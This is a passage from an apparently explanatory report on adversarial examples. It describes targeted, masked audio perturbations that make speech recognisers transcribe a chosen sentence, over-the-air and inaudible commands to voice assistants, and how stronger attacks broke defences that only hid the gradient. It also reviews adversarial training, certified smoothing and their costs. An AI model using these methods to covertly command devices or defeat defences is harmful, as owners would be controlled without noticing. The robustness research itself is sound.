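The improvement to −38 dB came from leaving each target letter alone once it was the recogniser's most likely choice. If the recogniser already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change, but the first method also made the A, B and C more certain.

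Removing speech from the transcript took the least noise. This may be why longer recordings were easier to turn into a chosen sentence, since the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep the useful ones. Music needs louder noise because it has no speech to reuse.

A single step along the gradient could cause errors but couldn't produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner took this as a sign that the near-linear behaviour of image networks doesn't carry over to sound. But the comparison is not quite fair, because producing a chosen sentence requires getting dozens of letters right at once, while misleading an image classifier requires changing only one label.

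### What people can hear

A single loudness figure is a poor guide to what people notice. Suppose the highest peak in a recording is 10,000, the perturbation reaches 282 (−31 dB), and the hiss between two words reaches 20. The perturbation is probably inaudible during the loudest word, but in the pause it is 14 times as high as the hiss and easy to hear, even though the formula still gives −31 dB.

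A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, an effect called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report that people could easily identify the perturbations in earlier attacks of this kind. Their attack used masking to hide its perturbations beneath the original sound, and it still produced the chosen sentence every time. A test with listeners confirmed that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible.

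Images have a similar problem, since the same change is easier to see in a plain blue sky than in fur. But for sound, usable models of how one sound masks another already exist, so an attacker can calculate which changes people are unlikely to hear.

### Playing the sound through the air

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings worked only as files. When they played one through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone, the network no longer transcribed it as the chosen sentence. Even adding slight random noise to the file spoiled the attack. As with the altered cat picture that a slight zoom restored, the perturbation worked only if it reached the network almost unchanged.

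Making a perturbation louder can make it more durable. To survive random noise at −30 dB, it had to be about 10 dB louder, which makes its peaks roughly three times as high. Surviving MP3 compression took about 15 dB more.

Fooling a network with sound played in a room is harder because echoes mix each moment of the sound with earlier ones, and the mixture depends on where the microphone is. Qin and colleagues made perturbations that still worked under realistic simulations of room effects, which is weaker evidence than playback in a real room. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that an earlier attack, CommanderSong, worked through the air but had been tested only on music.

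Carlini and Wagner mention other attacks through the air that play newly made sounds instead of disguising a command as ordinary speech. Some of these sounds are commands pitched too high for people to hear. These attacks show that a loudspeaker can control a voice assistant without the owner noticing, but they don't show that a slightly altered sentence could do the same.

### Crafted noise against newer recognisers

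Shah and colleagues also attacked the much newer recognisers in their test. They tried to cause as many errors as possible rather than produce a chosen sentence, using signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB. The noise is clearly audible at the lower ratios. The table shows the average rise in word error rate, in percentage points, next to the average score for natural conditions.

| Recogniser | Score under natural conditions | Noise made for each recording | One noise for all recordings |
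|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Canary-1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Wav2Vec was the worst of the three under natural conditions but the best at resisting noise crafted for each recording. As with images, a recogniser that copes well with ordinary difficulties isn't necessarily hard to attack. But Wav2Vec may have seemed more resistant only because the search for damaging noise worked less well on it.

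The last column matters most for live speech, because an attacker can't tailor noise to a sentence before someone says it. A single noise prepared in advance did much less damage, especially to Whisper. The researchers used the recognisers' weights to compute both kinds of noise, so these results don't show how easily someone could mislead a commercial service whose weights are secret.

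## What makes a model less sensitive, and at what cost?

The most reliable known way to make a network resist crafted noise is to train it on inputs containing that noise. This takes a lot of computation, lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs, and does little to help with changes like putting a hat on a cat. Other methods help with blur and fog, or give a mathematical guarantee for very small changes. This report has already described blurring before subsampling for shifted pixels, FlipDir for vision-language models, and broader training data for natural shifts.

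### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered every picture:

minimise over the weights: average of [ largest J(x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier, so every training step contains an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks for CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, roughly as follows:

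1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a random perturbation within the limit to each one.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each changing every pixel value by 2/255.
3. Give each altered picture its original label, so that a perturbed cat is still a "cat".
4. Change the weights to reduce the loss. Their loss also counts the answers on the clean pictures, and a setting controls the balance.
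5. Compute fresh perturbations for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

In the invented example with two clues, the shape of a tabby's ears and a faint pattern in its fur, adversarial training reduces the weight on the fur clue to zero. The attacker could reverse that clue, so any weight on it now increases the loss.

| Training | Errors on clean pictures | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
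| Ordinary | 0.4% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 16% | 18% |

The network has become far harder to attack because it ignores a clue that was very useful on clean pictures.

The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Using an attack with fewer steps saves time but can leave the network less resistant to attacks. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), a large transformer trained against an attack with one gradient step resisted one of the stronger test attacks less well than a smaller transformer did. When trained against two steps, the large transformer resisted it better than the smaller one.

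### The price on clean pictures

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives that missing score for 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist crafted noise. The table shows averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Test and limit | Clean accuracy | Gap to a similar network with ordinary training | Gap to the best ordinary network |
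|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The gap to a similar network better estimates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and often more training data. For most of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a closely related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

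*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* supports the ImageNet figure. In that paper, three sizes of one transformer reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%, a loss of 8 to 9 points.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 0% under attack, and an adversarially trained one with 64.0% and 35.0%. If all errors are equally bad, the second network gives more correct answers only when attackers have altered more than about 26% of the pictures, since 12.5 × 74% is roughly equal to 35.0 × 26%. Few people sorting photos of their cats face that many attacks. A website that filters banned pictures might, or it might have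 to treat one successful attack as worse than many ordinary errors.

Combining the answers of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. One such method, MixedNUTS, reaches 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy is close to the best on the list, and its clean accuracy is nearly 3 points higher than that of the network in first place.

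### The best scores so far

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network was one Bartoldson and colleagues had published two years earlier. The table gives the network with the highest robust accuracy in each test.

| Test and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
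|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

For comparison, a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.0% on the first test, and ordinary networks score zero. The ImageNet limit is half the main CIFAR-10 limit, so the scores on the two datasets don't show which task is harder.

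Small differences between networks' scores mean little. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for an ImageNet network listed at 59.6% on RobustBench. The higher figure comes from a sample of 1,000 pictures, and sampling alone could move a score by about 3 points.

### Would more computing power be enough?

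Robust accuracy has risen with larger networks and more training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures, made by generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. Better pictures reduce both B and E.

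They used the formula to balance network size against the amount of data, and matched the earlier record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. With more computation, they set the current record by training on 300 million generated pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Even with unlimited, perfect training pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The forecast is very uncertain because it extends over nine powers of ten, and it covers only networks and training methods like those in the experiments. Still, it suggests that scaling up alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

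People would score about 90% on this test, judging by a small study in which the researchers showed them the pictures that had fooled their best network. In about a tenth of the test pictures, the perturbation had changed the tiny, blurry image so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, most people didn't see a horse in one altered picture labelled "horse". This suggests that a network that sees exactly as people do would also get about one in ten pictures wrong, so the 73.7% score is about 16 points below human level.

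Other evidence suggests that robust networks still recognize images quite differently from people. For 18 networks, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured how many independent ways a picture can vary while the network still labels it with high confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in at most about 20 ways. More robust networks had lower numbers, but even the best had numbers far higher than that of natural photographs.

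Reznik and colleagues compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with the people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while a person's choice matched that of the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time.

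The four networks had to average 50%, because on every picture one of the two networks had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. Their scores near 50% therefore show only that none of them was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

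### A guarantee from a vote over noise

A high score under AutoAttack doesn't prove that no better attack exists. Randomised smoothing does give a proof, by replacing the network's single answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network label them all, and returns the most common label. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, mention 1,000 copies as an example. The network also trains on noisy pictures so that it can label them correctly.

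Suppose the network labels a share p of the noisy copies "tabby". An attacker then moves the original picture by an L2 distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change abruptly. It falls fastest if all the other answers lie behind a flat boundary straight ahead. In that worst case, the new share of "tabby" votes is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r / σ )

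where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. "Tabby" keeps more than half of the votes as long as r is smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network.

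The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is very probably true rather than certain. Even if all 1,000 copies are labelled "tabby", one can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius requires many more copies or stronger noise.

The dark hat in the first section had an L2 size of about 49, roughly 42 times the radius of 1.16. To cover it with p at 0.99, σ would have to be about 21, or 21 times the whole range from dark to full brightness. That much noise would make the cat unrecognizable. The radius is also too small to cover the usual crafted noise, because a change to all 150,528 values stays within 1.16 only if each value changes by less than about 0.8/255.

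The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the model labels 99% of the noisy copies of a cat in a sombrero as "sombrero", the method certifies "sombrero" with the same radius it would give "cat" at 99%.

Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what each layer of the network can output. RobustBench includes one network verified this way for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.2%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true value. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, less than half that of the record network.

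### More varied training pictures

For fog, blur and compression, a cheaper method works better than adversarial training. AugMix, published in 2020, distorts each training picture in several random ways, for example with a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colours, and blends the results with the original. The loss also rewards similar answers to the original and the blended copies. NoisyMix, from 2022, adds random noise to this recipe. Croce and colleagues list these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C:

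| Training | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 39.5% |
| Photographs plus copies repainted in artistic styles | 75.0% | 45.8% |
| AugMix | 77.3% | 49.3% |
| NoisyMix | 76.9% | 53.3% |

AugMix gains almost 10 points on corrupted pictures and loses no accuracy on clean ones. The one adversarially trained network in the same ranking, a wider version of ResNet-50, scores 68.6% on clean pictures and 36.1% on corrupted ones. Part of the NoisyMix gain may come from the test, since several of ImageNet-C's corruptions are forms of random noise. RobustBench added a second set of corruptions in 2022, partly because some networks may have been fitted too closely to the first.

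Combining augmentation with a mild form of adversarial training can work better than either alone. One small network classified 84.1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when trained with a variant of adversarial training by Kireev and colleagues, 86.6% with a version of AugMix, and 88.5% with both. Adversarial training at the full 8/255 would be a poor choice here, because it lowers accuracy in fog, as described earlier.

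### Would photographs of cats in costume help?

The obvious way to help a model recognize cats in hats is to add pictures of them to the training set. Nobody seems to have measured whether training on one accessory helps with others, but the earlier example of the tabby in a sombrero suggests what to expect.

In that example, the hat lowered the "tabby" logit from 8 to 6 and raised the "sombrero" logit from 5 to 9. Suppose that training on many tabbies in sombreros makes the network rely more on whiskers and body shape, so a hat lowers the "tabby" logit by 1 instead of 2. Suppose the training also stops the network from raising the "sombrero" logit when a cat is wearing the hat.

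| Accessory | "Tabby" against its main rival before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sombrero | 6 against 9 | 7 against 5 |
| Mortarboard, which has its own label | 6 against 9 | 7 against 9 |
| Knitted cap, with "Egyptian cat" as the rival | 6 against 6.5 | 7 against 6.5 |

The network's greater reliance on whiskers helps with every hat, and is enough for it to recognise the tabby in the knitted cap. But what it learned about sombreros does not reduce the evidence for a mortarboard. These numbers are invented, but two measured results described earlier show a similar pattern. Training on shrunken pictures made a network steadier mainly on shrunken pictures, and training on altered colour saturation hardly helped with video frames.

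If only cats wear sombreros in the training set, the network may learn that a sombrero means "cat", just as it learned that a feeder means "hummingbird". The set should include dogs in sombreros, sombreros on their own, and many kinds of accessory instead of many pictures of one. To check whether the network can handle accessories it hasn't seen, a tester could leave some out of training, such as mortarboards and shower caps, and measure accuracy on pictures that include them.

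### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many published defences against crafted noise seemed strong until someone tested them with well-designed attacks. Such defences usually hide or distort the gradient, which makes the attacker's search fail without moving the decision boundary.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 can make it appear robust without making it harder to fool. The labels keep the same order, so the network's answers don't change, but a margin of 3 becomes 300. The probability of a wrong label is now about e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. An attacker who notices the scaling can divide the logits by 100 and succeed as easily as before.

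Randomness can hide the gradient too, because each calculation of it gives a different direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described such cases in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues draw on their methods. RobustBench accepts only networks with usable gradients and no random steps, but its list still contains several defences that failed. One, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a longer search. Four others score below 2%. The score of a network built on differential equations fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers also tried perturbations computed on the ordinary robust network it was based on.

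A 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan seemed more promising. It gives the network several copies of the picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small changes of colour and position. Several of the network's layers then each score the labels, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that no single layer can dominate. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, about as good as the record at the time and with much less computation. When they altered a blank picture so that the network would label it "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, which people had taken as a sign of real robustness.

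Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and attacked it on 100 pictures at 8/255. The first two rows of the table are separate tests, and each later row adds something to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
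| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest single drop came from computing the perturbation without CrossMax, which had been hiding the gradient, and then using that perturbation against the full defence. Averaging over random changes had earlier produced the turtle labelled "rifle". None of these techniques was new, so a more thorough first test could have exposed the weakness. Even a simple check would have raised doubts, because on a version of the network deliberately built to have an error near every picture, the original attack found only 60% of these errors.

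Zhang and colleagues re-tested the smaller published version of the defence because the larger networks behind the 72% claim were not public. Their first report also contained a bug. Each stage of the attack measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. The corrected attack still broke the defence, and the researchers now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

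### Declining to answer

A program can also withhold an answer when its labels for slightly changed copies of a picture differ. If a cat-flap camera labels three shifted copies "tabby", "tabby" and "Egyptian cat", it can take another photograph. This method needs no new training and suits pictures near a decision boundary, where a one-pixel shift can change the answer.

Wani and colleagues' results for shifted pictures allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, and at least one of eight shifts changed its answer for 16.8% of the pictures. Suppose the model declined to answer on exactly those pictures. Even if all its answers on them had been wrong, it would still be wrong on 21.5% of all the pictures, or about 26% of those it did answer. In reality some of the declined answers would have been right, so the error rate would be higher.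 Most of this model's errors stay the same when the picture is shifted, so checking whether the copies agree can't reveal them.

The classifier's error on the tabby in the sombrero is probably stable too. It answered "sombrero" with 95.3% probability, and shifting the image by a few pixels would seldom change its answer.

Checking whether a network's answers to transformed copies of an input disagree catches only attacks that weren't designed to survive the transformations. It would have exposed the tabby picture that the network labelled "desktop computer" but recognised as a cat again after a slight zoom. It would not have exposed a perturbation optimised over many zooms and angles. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested a related defence, which combines a network's answers to transformed copies, and found that it gave less protection than expected against attacks designed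 around the transformations. An attacker who can't force a wrong answer may also settle for making the program refuse to answer.

Whether giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one depends on what happens next. A photo album can put the doubtful pictures in a folder for the owner to sort. But if the model controlling a cat flap gives no answer, the flap stays shut and the cat is left outside, just as it would be if the model had mislabelled it.
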